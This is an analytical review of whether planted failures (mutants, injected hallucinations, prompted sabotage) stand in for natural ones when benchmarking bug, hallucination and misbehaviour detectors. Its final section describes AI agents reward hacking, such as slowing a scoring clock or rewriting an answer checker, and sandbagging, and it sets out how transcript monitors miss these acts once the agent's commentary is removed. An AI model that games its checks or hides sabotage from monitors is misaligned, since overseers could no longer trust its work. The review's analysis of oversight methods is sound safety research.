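Planting bugs by hand is slow, so researchers usually automate it. A *mutant* is a copy of a program with one small change made by a fixed rule, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Researchers grade test suites, which are collections of automatic checks that compare a program's output with the right answer, by how many mutants they detect. Mutants rarely look like real faults, which often involve several lines and need complicated fixes.

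Inserted bugs, called mutants, may still be useful substitutes for real ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) compared the two in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using test suites written by developers and suites generated by software. They found a statistically significant correlation between a suite's detection of mutants and its detection of real faults. The correlation did not depend on code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run.

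A correlation is enough for choosing between test suites but not for error seeding. As with commutable materials, the ranking can be right even if every suite catches far fewer real faults than mutants, but an estimate of how many real faults remain would then be badly wrong. Larger suites also tend to catch more mutants and more real faults, so differences in size can produce some of the correlation. Researchers still considered the relation between mutants and real faults an open question in 2018, when roughly a fifth of software testing studies relied on mutants.

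One response has been to make planted faults look more natural. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes work that uses machine learning to do this, which implicitly assumes that a fault that looks real is realistic. The paper distinguishes how a fault looks from how the faulty program behaves. Faults that look the same can easily behave very differently. For example, changing "less than" to "less than or equal" may crash a program every time it runs, or it may matter for only one input in a million.

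The kind of similarity that matters between inserted and real bugs depends on the detector. A test suite runs the program, so its results depend only on behaviour, but a language model that reviews code by reading it may be very sensitive to how the code looks. Evidence that mutants work for comparing test suites is therefore only weak evidence that they work for comparing AI reviewers.

### Bugs written by language models

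Language models can now plant bugs that look more natural than mutants, but getting the right mixture of bugs is harder. In *Synthetic Students*, MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to insert bugs into Java programs and compared the results with 18 kinds of mistake that an earlier study had counted in students' code. When the prompt gave no guidance, 68.8% of the requested bugs were outside those 18 kinds. This fell to 9.6% when the prompt listed the students' mistakes and how common each was, and the distribution of bugs no longer differed significantly from the students'.

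The reported statistics are consistent with a comparison of only three broad groups of mistakes, and large differences remained within those groups. For example, mismatched parentheses made up 33.1% of the students' mistakes but only 17.6% of GPT-4's, even when the prompt included the frequencies. GPT-4 also often added a comment describing the bug it had inserted. If a tester overlooked these comments, a detector could pass the test by reading them rather than by finding the bug in the code.

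In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked whether people could tell such bugs from real ones. Two annotators read 196 faulty programs by Claude Sonnet 4 and 205 by students without knowing which were which. They took 83.7% of the model's programs for students' work. The researchers do not report how often the annotators recognised the students' own programs, which makes this figure hard to interpret, since an annotator who answered "student" every time would have reached 100%.

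The annotators also rated the model's errors as more plausible than the real ones, at 4.27 out of 5 compared with 3.78. Keramati and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of error involved. Faulty conditions and off-by-one mistakes made up 68% of the model's errors but 37% of the students'. Another 28% of the students' programs, compared with 7% of the model's, didn't fit any named category, often because they contained several errors. The prompts had asked the model for exactly one error per program. Each planted bug may therefore look convincing, but the set as a whole would rarely test a detector on the messier programs that students write.

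### OpenAI's critics

In an early large test of AI reviewers, OpenAI paid people to plant bugs in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written. These models are long out of date, but the study is still informative because its planted and natural bugs came from the same stream of programming questions.

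For the planted set, contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI also gave them access to a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement made the bugs noticeably subtler, even though OpenAI didn't enforce it strictly. For the natural set, the researchers used answers from ordinary ChatGPT training where a human rater had marked the answer down and pointed out a clear problem.

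The planted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural ones and, on average, more severe, whereas the usual worry is that planted failures are too obvious. Much of this difference is explained by how OpenAI collected the two sets. A natural bug was included only if somebody had already noticed it, while the contractors were trying to plant bugs that a critic would miss.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to the humans' more than 80% of the time for planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's to the humans' in 63% of comparisons for natural bugs.

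That drop doesn't show that recall fell, because preferences also depend on style and on how many false complaints a critique contains, and the human reviewers had an easier job on the natural set. The main measure also differed: for planted bugs it was whether the critique mentioned the particular bug, and for natural bugs it was whether the critique missed any serious problem. The study therefore gives no figure for the gap between planted and natural bugs.

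It does show that the two sets can rank critics differently. Without its final search step, which sampled many critiques and picked a good one, CriticGPT missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. In laboratory medicine's terms, the planted bugs were not commutable for this pair. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained planted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. They also note that it made fewer false complaints and had received less training than ChatGPT. When they compared it with a version of ChatGPT with a more similar amount of training, it did better on both sets.

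The researchers checked whether editing had left trivial traces by training classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models struggled, which is reassuring, and larger ones did better. But a classifier can also succeed by recognising the bug itself, so the larger models' better results don't prove that editing left traces.

In another experiment, the researchers looked for natural errors that people had missed by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. Most of the answers weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques lowered the ratings of only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount. The comparison slightly favors CriticGPT,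 since the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged. The results are good evidence that CriticGPT could find natural errors that a person had missed, but the experiment didn't measure how many it failed to find.

### Two kinds of bug in the same 42 designs

A fairer comparison would put planted and natural bugs in the same setting and score them the same way. Mahmud (2026) does this in *RTLReviewBench*, which tests how well language models review Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The model gets a specification and one module of code and must decide, without running the code, whether the module is correct or buggy.

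For each of 42 designs, the benchmark has a correct module, one with a natural bug and one with a synthetic bug. The natural bugs are failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of coding models. The synthetic ones are mutants, made by changing a single operation or value in the correct module. Mahmud simulated all the modules and kept a pair only if the correct module passed its test and the buggy one failed. Twelve models each reviewed every module, which gives 504 verdicts on each kind of bug.

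| | Natural bugs | Synthetic bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Recall | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| Correct modules rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

Recall was only 3.8 percentage points lower for natural bugs than for planted ones, but the reviewers missed three times as many of them. Which difference matters depends on whether the goal is to estimate the total number of natural bugs or the number missed. Error seeding would estimate the total quite well, at 476 × 504 / 495 = 485 instead of 504, but it would put the number missed at about nine instead of 28.

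Ten of the twelve models missed fewer synthetic bugs than natural ones. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one synthetic bug and no natural ones. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, made nine of the 28 natural misses and four of the nine synthetic ones. Without it, the models missed 19 of 462 natural bugs and 5 of 462 synthetic ones, so the result doesn't depend on one weak model.

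The false rejections are a useful check because the correct modules were identical in both conditions. They fell by 6%, from 111 to 104, presumably because the models don't always give the same verdict twice, while misses fell by 68%. The synthetic bugs did not distort the estimate of the false positive rate, which depends only on correct modules. False alarms are the bigger problem for most of these reviewers. Across the benchmark's full set of 114 pairs, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

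Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because the change is a single visible token, while a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. This explanation is plausible but untested. The kind of mutant also seems to matter. In the full set of 50 synthetic bugs, the models missed 5.0% of the mutants that swap the two outcomes of a conditional expression, but only 0.8% of all the other mutants. The miss rate for natural bugs was 5.6%, so a test using only these swaps might have shown almost no gap between mutants and natural bugs, though the 5.0% is based on just six misses on ten designs.

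Counting verdicts can also overstate how much a reviewer understands. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct modules, so it would label many buggy ones correctly even without noticing a bug. Mahmud had other models check the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections in the full set, and a person reviewed the doubtful ones. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect. Llama flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. Explanations for the synthetic bugs were not checked, so the gap in recall could be larger or smaller than 3.8 points if only correctly explained detections counted.

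The sample is also smaller than it looks. Mahmud reports a p-value below 0.001, but the test behind it treats the 504 pairs of verdicts as independent. They come from only 42 designs, and a bug that fools one model is likely to fool others. Llama's nine natural misses must be on nine different designs. No other model missed more than three, so the remaining 19 misses could all be on the same three designs. The totals don't show whether they were. Statisticians use a standard formula to adjust for this kind of clustering:

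effective sample size = 504 / (1 + 11ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same design, and 11 is the number of models minus one. If ρ were 0.2, the 504 verdicts would be worth about 158 independent ones. A better analysis would count misses per design and resample the 42 designs. Anyone could do this, because Mahmud has released all the responses. The evidence that natural bugs were harder to detect is good, but "three times as many misses" is a rough figure, and it covers bugs from only one family of code-writing models.

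Another weakness of natural bugs is that something has to establish that they are bugs, and it can be wrong. Software testers call this the *oracle*, and here it was the simulation. The benchmark originally had 120 pairs, some with bugs from a specially trained version of the code-writing model. Mahmud found that the simulation had wrongly marked three of that version's modules as buggy. Their logic was correct, but they contained an explicit delay instruction, so their outputs arrived too late for the simulated test. Reviewers who called these modules correct were counted as missing bugs, so most reviewers appeared to miss at least 30% of the bugs from this source. On the remaining bugs from the same source, nine of the twelve models missed none.

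Mahmud found three more faulty labels of a similar kind. The six mislabeled pairs were 5% of the benchmark but accounted for 59 of its 118 apparent misses. Removing them cut the miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. None of them is among the 42 matched designs, so they don't explain the gap between natural and synthetic bugs.

The audit took place after the models had given their verdicts, so there was some risk of removing only the labels that counted against them. However, Mahmud chose cases to inspect by how slightly the modules had failed in simulation, and also published the results for all 120 pairs. The main set still includes one doubtful label in the other direction, on a module that is labeled correct but contradicts its specification. All twelve models rejected it for that reason, and the benchmark counts these as twelve false rejections.

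## Injected and natural hallucinations

A *hallucination* is content in a model's output that the relevant source or the facts don't support. *HaluEval* (2023), an early benchmark, uses the term for content that either conflicts with an existing source or can't be verified from available knowledge. Content can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, if a report gives the wrong year for an election, a model's summary that repeats the year is faithful to the report but false, while silently correcting the year would make the summary true but unfaithful. Testers therefore have to decide which evidence to check outputs against before labelling them. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) count only conflicts with the supplied document, so an answer that accurately repeats a mistaken or irrelevant passage passes.

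Injected errors come already labelled, but they can be much easier to detect than natural ones. Recall on injected and natural bugs differed by only 3.8 percentage points in the matched comparison, but the difference can exceed 50 points for hallucinations.

### Where the errors come from

In their survey of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov distinguish three origins:

| Origin | How the errors arise | Examples | Likely distortion |
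|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | A model makes them while doing the intended task, and people label them afterwards | RAGTruth: answers based on supplied documents | Rates and types of error vary with the model and the task |
| Semi-natural | A model makes them under conditions chosen to provoke errors | PsiloQA: questions without the document needed to answer them. HaluEval-Wild: real user questions likely to cause trouble | Too many errors of the kind that the conditions provoke |
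| Synthetic | Researchers create them directly | FAVA-Bench: factual errors inserted into text. HaluEval: false answers written by ChatGPT | Traces of the method used to make them |

They conclude that a detector's performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. They infer this from how the benchmarks are constructed, as they did not run the same detectors on all three kinds.

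Their one experiment does reveal a complication in scoring natural errors. It used 154 English outputs in which several annotators had marked the hallucinated words. Belikova and Rykov scored each annotator's marks as if they had come from a detector, with the majority view of the other annotators as the right answer. The measure was F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) and is high only if both are:

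F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average F1 was 0.65 when counted character by character and 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly. Annotators often agree roughly on where an error is but not on where it starts and ends, so even a careful person would fall well short of a perfect score. Injected errors have exact boundaries, so some of the gap between scores on injected and natural errors may come from the labels rather than the detectors.

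### Errors in image captions

*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on injected and real errors in captions of the same 1,000 images. The images were screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a caption of about 200 words for each image, and paid annotators corrected the factual errors while keeping the rest of the wording. By comparing the original and corrected captions, the researchers located 1,724 real errors, spread over 63% of the captions.

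They injected errors into the corrected captions in a loop:

1. Gemini 3 Flash changes details in the caption, such as a colour, a number or the position of an object.
2. GPT-5.2 reads the altered caption without seeing the image and tries to pick out the errors.
3. The researchers remove the errors that GPT-5.2 found, because a reader could spot them from the text alone.
4. Gemini 3 Flash gets a report of what GPT-5.2 caught and why, and tries again.

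After two rounds, the remaining errors were much harder to find. GPT-5.2, this time given the image, had an F1 of 0.63 on errors injected without the loop and 0.43 on errors that survived it. A third round made no further difference.

The researchers then asked each model to copy out a caption and mark the hallucinated words. These are the F1 scores for nine of the models:

| Model | Injected errors | Real errors |
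|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Seed2.0-pro | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Most of these models now have newer versions, which may do better. But the gap is striking because the images are the same and the researchers took care to make the injected errors difficult.

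The two sets may differ in how common errors are, which affects F1 and could exaggerate the gap. Recall doesn't depend on how common errors are, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's recall was 66% on injected errors and 10% on real ones. The different mixtures of errors in the two sets could also exaggerate the gap, but it appears within each type of error as well. The same model found 72% of injected colour errors and 10% of real ones. For misread text in the image, its best category, it found 88% of injected errors and 40% of real ones.

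The scores on real errors may also be too low because of how they were averaged. The reported F1 scores don't quite follow from the reported precision and recall, which suggests that they are averages over captions. If the 37% of captions without real errors all counted as zero, they would lower the average. But correcting for this would raise Gemini 3 Pro Preview's F1 score only from 0.10 to 0.16.

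Wrong labels are harder to rule out. Annotators earned 17 yuan for a caption with errors and 12 for one without. Wang and colleagues intended the higher rate to reward careful checking, but it also gave annotators a reason to change details they merely doubted. If such a detail was accurate, a detector that didn't flag it would lose points.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the way errors arise, since an injected error is a small change to a clean text, while a real one is tied to the process that generated the caption. The two kinds of error also tend to affect different details. An injector alters correct statements, most of which concern things that Gemini 3 Pro could see well enough to describe. The model's real errors are concentrated in details that it couldn't make out or didn't check, and other models probably struggle with the same ones. In one example, a caption of a Mac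 screenshot lists the Safari icon in the dock, where it usually is, but the icon isn't there. Most of the models failed to catch the error, presumably because they also relied on the usual layout.

### Ranking detectors and measuring them

Testers use benchmarks to choose the best detector and to predict how many failures it will catch. Injected errors are useless for that prediction here. GPT-5.4's recall was 61% for injected errors but 9% for hallucinated words in real captions.

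Wang and colleagues argue that injected errors are still suitable for the first purpose, because they rank the models in much the same order as real errors do. The rank correlation between the two sets of F1 scores was 0.856, where 1 would mean an identical order.

That number depends heavily on telling good models from very bad ones. The full results have 15 entries, including several that found almost nothing in either set. Of the 100 pairs of entries with different scores on real errors, 87 are in the same order on injected errors. Among the seven best entries on real errors, only 12 of 19 such pairs are in the same order, where guessing would get about half, and the rank correlation is about 0.37. Some decline is inevitable when the comparison covers a narrower range. The scores of these seven on real errors also differ by only 0.05 from best to worst, so their order on real errors may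 be partly noise.

Choosing the model that scored highest on injected errors would have worked well. That model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, came second on real errors, only 0.01 behind Qwen3.5-397B. But injected errors give a badly wrong comparison between some pairs of models. GPT-5.2 scored almost five times as high as Claude Opus 4.6 on injected errors but slightly lower on real ones, so the injected errors are not commutable for that pair.

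A tester also couldn't correct the level here by measuring the gap for one model and applying it to the others, because the gap varied too much between models. The score on real errors was 12% of the score on injected errors for GPT-5.2, 21% for Qwen3.5-397B and 78% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Errors in peer reviews

Injected errors look more useful in *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which used them as training data. The task was to find statements in a review of a scientific paper that the paper doesn't support, such as a complaint that an experiment is missing when the paper includes it.

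Lin and colleagues started with nine broad types of error, including wrong numbers and exaggeration. Language models divided these into 205 specific types, such as changing the year of a citation, and human experts checked the result. The model Qwen3-32B then rewrote sentences from real reviews so that each contained one of these errors. An automatic check discarded rewrites that kept the original meaning.

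Existing hallucination detectors did no better than chance at telling whether a whole review contained an injected error. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on the injected errors had a recall of 85% and a precision of 96%. Because about half of the test reviews contained errors, these figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 4%.

Annotators identified 20 natural hallucinations in 1,161 reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS conference. A detector trained only on injected errors in reviews from another conference, ICLR, found all 20, with a false positive rate of 22.1%.

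Assuming that the 20 errors were in 20 different reviews, the other 1,141 reviews were clean, and the detector flagged about 252 of them:

precision = 20 / (20 + 252) = 7.4%

An editor who acted on every flag would wrongly accuse more than twelve reviewers for each one who had made an error. The detector is more useful as a filter, because it reduces the number of reviews to check from 1,161 to 272. About one in 14 of those contains a genuine error, compared with one in 58 of the full set. The false positive rate would have to fall below 2% for precision to reach 50% at this base rate.

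Perfect recall on 20 items also leaves the detector's true recall uncertain. A detector with a true recall of R catches all 20 with probability R²⁰. This is about 2.5% when R is 0.83, so the exact 95% interval for recall runs from about 83% to 100%. The result also covers only the errors that the annotators found, and they may have overlooked subtle ones. If the detector missed any of those too, its true recall is lower, and if it flagged any of them, its precision is higher than 7.4%.

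Recall was 100% on natural errors and 85% on injected ones, but this difference doesn't show that natural errors are easier to detect. The detector also flagged a much larger share of clean reviews in the natural test, and flagging more reviews raises recall. A fair comparison would measure recall on both kinds of error at the same false positive rate.

The clean items may explain part of the increase in false alarms. Lin and colleagues kept only reviews that agreed with the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary of the discussion, to avoid injecting errors into reviews that already contained some. The detector therefore learned what clean reviews look like from an unusually reliable sample. When the researchers inspected 200 flagged reviews from a larger set, they also found false alarms where a reviewer had only quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper. The clean items in a planted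 test, like the planted failures, can be unrepresentative.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors had simply learned Qwen3-32B's writing style. They had Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B inject errors using the same list and procedure. The detectors had never seen errors written by these two models, but their detection F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average.

This is good evidence that a quirk of one model doesn't explain the results, but a detector could still do well by noticing machine-written sentences, whichever model wrote them. In all three versions, a language model had rewritten the faulty sentences and a person had written the clean ones. The 20 genuine errors are better evidence on this point because no injector had touched them.

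### What the wording gives away

A *construction artefact* is a difference between planted and clean items that comes from how the researchers made them rather than from the failure itself. For example, if the false answers in a test are usually longer than the true ones, a detector can score well by measuring length. Probes that read activations can also rely on such artefacts, because activations carry information about wording.

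Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detection methods on six collections of hallucinations and compared them with a control that uses only the text. They call four of the collections "teacher-forced", meaning that the researchers supply the answers in the prompt and the model doesn't write its own. The control works as follows:

1. Turn the hallucinated answer and the reference answer into lists of word weights. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in that answer but rare in the collection.
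2. Calculate how similar the two lists are.
3. Use this similarity as the detector's score and compute its AUROC.
4. Compare it with the AUROC of each method that reads activations. If the method isn't at least 0.05 better, treat its result as a possible artefact.

When an AUROC exceeded 0.85, Hussain and Kantarcioglu also resampled the test items 1,000 times to get a confidence interval, and shuffled the labels to confirm that the score then fell to about 0.5.

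These are the results on four of the collections for the control and two probes, both applied to Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA, from 2023, is a simple probe on one layer at the last token. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, uses the differences between four of the upper layers.

| | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
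| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

On HaluEval, the control scored almost as high as two methods that reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00, and slightly higher than DRIFT. ChatGPT had selected HaluEval's false answers for being plausible and difficult, but their wording evidently still differed from that of the true answers.

The comparison with the control is not quite fair, however, because the control uses the reference answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. Its high score shows that the false answers differ in wording from the true ones, but not that someone could recognise a false answer by its wording alone. Training a classifier on single answers would test that directly. SAPLMA's poor result on HaluEval is also puzzling, since a trained probe should be able to exploit an obvious difference in wording.

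Hussain and Kantarcioglu avoided this problem in another experiment, where they ran DRIFT on HaluEval again but let the model write its own answers. The AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This drop is close to a direct measurement of the gap between one detector's performance on planted and natural hallucinations, although the new answers may also have been harder or easier to judge.

The researchers name SAPLMA and DRIFT as the methods that passed their tests. Both beat the control on HaluBench by about 0.14 and averaged 0.88 there across twelve models. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA beat the control by 0.06 and DRIFT by only 0.04. Two other trained probes also passed on HaluBench but did not beat the control on TruthfulQA. Most of the methods that need no labelled examples did little better than guessing on most collections.

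Some of the paper's figures conflict. The control scores about 0.50 on HaluBench in a diagram but 0.77 in the main results. According to the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results include a 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers. If the 0.78 is correct, that method detected natural errors fairly well.

### The errors in HaluBench

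The success of SAPLMA and DRIFT depends largely on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as a collection of freely generated answers. But Ravi and colleagues, who built it, say that for four of its six sources they had GPT-4o change correct answers into false ones that differed as little as possible. In one example, the question is which team kicked the longest field goal in an American football game. The Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one, and the planted answer is "Rams".

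This produced 2,000 planted errors. The errors from a fifth source, HaluEval, are also synthetic. Only the sixth, RAGTruth, contributes natural errors, and it has 160. Natural errors therefore make up at most about 7% of the failures in HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 items and don't say which sources the items came from, but a random sample would consist mostly of planted errors and their matching clean answers.

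DRIFT trained on HaluEval reached 0.73 on HaluBench but only 0.51 on RAGTruth, as one would expect if HaluBench shares items or artefacts with HaluEval. The two surviving probes did well on a collection of mainly planted errors but no better than guessing on natural ones.

HaluBench also shows that a summary score can hide a gap in performance. GPT-4o, acting as a judge that reads the text, was right on 84.3% of items in both DROP, the source of the football question, and RAGTruth. Half of the DROP items contain errors, but only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth items do, so a judge that passed every item would score 50% on DROP and 82.2% on RAGTruth. GPT-4o beat that baseline by 34.3 percentage points on DROP but only 2.1 on RAGTruth.

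The probes may have failed on RAGTruth for a reason other than the errors being natural. Various older models wrote the dataset's labeled answers, so the probes were presumably reading the activations of a model processing another model's text. If a model's activations reveal a hallucination mainly while the model is producing it, this test would miss the signal. In a better test, each model would write its own answers and people would label them.

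## Cheating and sabotage in agent transcripts

An injected hallucination changes a few words in a text, and the detector can compare that text with its source. But an agent may cheat with a single command among hundreds, and deciding whether that command is cheating requires understanding the task.

These tests cover two kinds of misbehaviour. One is reward hacking. For example, an agent told to make a training script faster might skip the training and hand in the original model. The other is *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than one could, for example by making a subtle mistake or giving up early. Some researchers also use the word for outright sabotage. A reward hack usually leaves evidence in the output, such as altered code, but a sandbagged answer can look exactly like an honest failure.

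### The MALT transcripts

In October 2025, METR released MALT, a dataset for testing monitors, which are detectors that read an agent's transcript. It has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research:

| Part of the dataset | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Natural misbehaviour | 171 |
| Prompted or edited misbehaviour | 1,505 |
| Benign, checked by a person | 1,014 |
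| Presumed benign, not checked | 8,229 |

The natural part includes 103 cases of reward hacking and 32 in which the agent gave up with plenty of resources left. METR found the reward hacks by investigating suspiciously high scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and having models classify transcripts. A person then reviewed each one.

The same search found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, including the most severe, so METR prompted a model to produce them. Prompting worked badly for reward hacking. As a result, the reward hacks in MALT are mostly natural and the sandbagging is mostly planted. Neither failure has many examples of both kinds, so the dataset can't be used to measure the planted-natural gap for either. It also can't show how often agents misbehave in real coding sessions, because METR searched for misbehaviour where it expected to find it.

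### Signs of the instruction

To produce examples of sandbagging, METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to misbehave in various ways without revealing it in its code or outputs. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning. Unprompted sabotage would not include such mentions, so they would have revealed which cases were planted.

METR therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, remove the references to the instructions and change nothing else. In one transcript, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

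The reasoning in every other transcript, including the benign ones, went through the same editor. Otherwise, only the planted transcripts could have contained Claude Sonnet 4's wording, and a detector might have learned to recognise it. METR checked a hundred edited traces and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the edits could still be wrong.

This was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the two groups equal. The editor had instructions to return a trace unchanged if it found nothing to fix, so it presumably rewrote far more in the prompted transcripts than in the benign ones. A text-only control like the one for hallucinations could test whether this left a detectable difference. The edited sentence is also still an open statement of intent. A model with its own motive for sabotage might never write "I want to sabotage this task", especially if it suspected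 someone would read its reasoning.

All the prompted sandbagging in MALT came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a classifier trained on it could learn to recognise that model instead of sandbagging. *RH-Detect*, which includes part of MALT, reduces this risk by pairing each bad transcript with a benign one from the same task and model where it can.

### Detection without the agent's commentary

How much monitors rely on what an agent writes about its own actions can be measured by removing the commentary and leaving the actions alone. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, did this with 3,632 reward hacks in 331 task environments. They had told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass each task's automatic tests without solving it as intended. GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each hack looked in three versions:

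| Version of the hack | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% |
| Sanitised: reasoning rewritten to leave out mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Stripped: only the commands and their results | 0.92 | 44% |

Without the commentary, the monitor missed about 1,400 hacks that it had caught in the original version. The AUROC fell by only 0.05 because it covers every threshold, including many that raise far too many false alarms to be usable.

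The drop in recall is large, but the comparison is flawed because Bercovich and colleagues altered the hacks and apparently left the 2,352 honest transcripts as they were. The average suspicion score for honest transcripts is 0.1777 in all three conditions, and *RH-Detect* counts 7,264 altered transcripts, exactly two per hack. The monitor was therefore tested on hacks without commentary and honest work with commentary. If stripping a transcript makes any agent look less suspicious, stripping the honest ones would have lowered their scores too, and the true loss of recall is smaller than it appears. The true loss is larger if honest agents look innocent partly because they explain themselves. Stripping the honest transcripts as well would settle this.

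The honest transcripts also came from agents that had not received the instruction to hack, so the monitor may have been reacting partly to an agent's talk of looking for loopholes, whether or not the agent went on to use one. The dataset includes 1,216 runs in which an agent received the instruction but solved the task properly, and these would be a good control. If the monitor flagged many of them, it would be detecting the instruction rather than the hack. The reported monitoring results do not include these runs.

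METR ran a similar test on MALT and got a different result. Hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference to the detection of reward hacking but clearly hurt the detection of sandbagging. The reward hacking result is weak because few of the reward hacks had visible reasoning to hide. The sandbagging result is partly due to the labels. Some transcripts count as misbehaviour only because the agent considered in its reasoning whether the task was the kind to sabotage, so hiding the reasoning may leave nothing to detect.

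The effect also depends on the monitor. In *RH-Detect*, removing the reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950, left GPT-5 Nano's at 0.816, and raised that of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849.

### The monitors' results on MALT

METR's monitors were language models that rated each transcript from 0 to 10. Long transcripts had to be split into chunks, so each chunk began with the first five messages to remind the monitor of the task. The best monitor was GPT-5:

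| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the failures | largely natural | largely prompted |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 87% | 78% |

METR summarises the recall as 80 to 90%. It used a false positive rate of 5% because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. If one run in a hundred contained a reward hack, about 15% of the runs flagged at this setting would contain one.

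The monitor did better on the failure that was largely natural, but this doesn't mean that natural failures are easier to detect. The two columns describe different behaviours, and sandbagging would probably be harder to detect than reward hacking even if both were natural. The natural hacks were also ones METR had managed to find. With about 100 of them, a measured recall of 87% is compatible with a true recall of about 80% to 92%.

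Monitors missed some surprisingly obvious cheating. In one task, an agent that had to make code run faster replaced the scoring program's clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't interfered with any timers. While evaluating GPT-5, METR also noticed that its monitors had missed several obvious hacks, which METR found in other ways.

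METR writes that the prompted examples are often obvious, that agents may be able to misbehave more subtly, and that monitor accuracy on MALT may therefore be inflated. An agent could sandbag competently by imitating a weaker model, which would be detectable only by comparing results across many tasks. METR considers good performance on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

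*RH-Detect* offers some evidence on whether natural hacks are harder to detect, because it records whether the hacks in each source were prompted. Of the detectors with results on all six sources, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, another collection of agent transcripts, than on the other four sources, and their recall was 25 to 28 points lower. But the hacks in TRACE were prompted, while those in Countdown-Code, one of the easier sources, were unprompted. In Countdown-Code, a model plays an arithmetic game and can cheat by rewriting the file that checks its answer. The four detectors classified 98% to 100% of these items correctly.

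An unprompted hack can evidently be very easy to detect if the transcript is short and the cheating is obvious. MALT and TRACE have long transcripts in which agents use many tools, which may explain their difficulty better than the origin of the hacks does, but the sources differ in too many ways to be sure. *RH-Detect* excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, which removed about a third of the hacks taken from MALT, so the full set may be even harder.

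### Wrong labels on clean transcripts

Natural transcripts are useful as clean items only if they are correctly labeled as benign. METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed benign have the wrong label. That is about 490 transcripts, nearly five times the number of known natural reward hacks.

These errors would badly distort a measurement of the false positive rate. When a monitor correctly flags a mislabelled failure, the test counts it as a false alarm. If e is the share of wrong labels, R the monitor's recall on the mislabelled failures and F its true false positive rate, then

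measured false positive rate = eR + (1 − e)F

With e at 6% and R at 87%, the first term alone comes to 5.2%:

| True false positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 6.2% |
| 0.1% | 5.3% |

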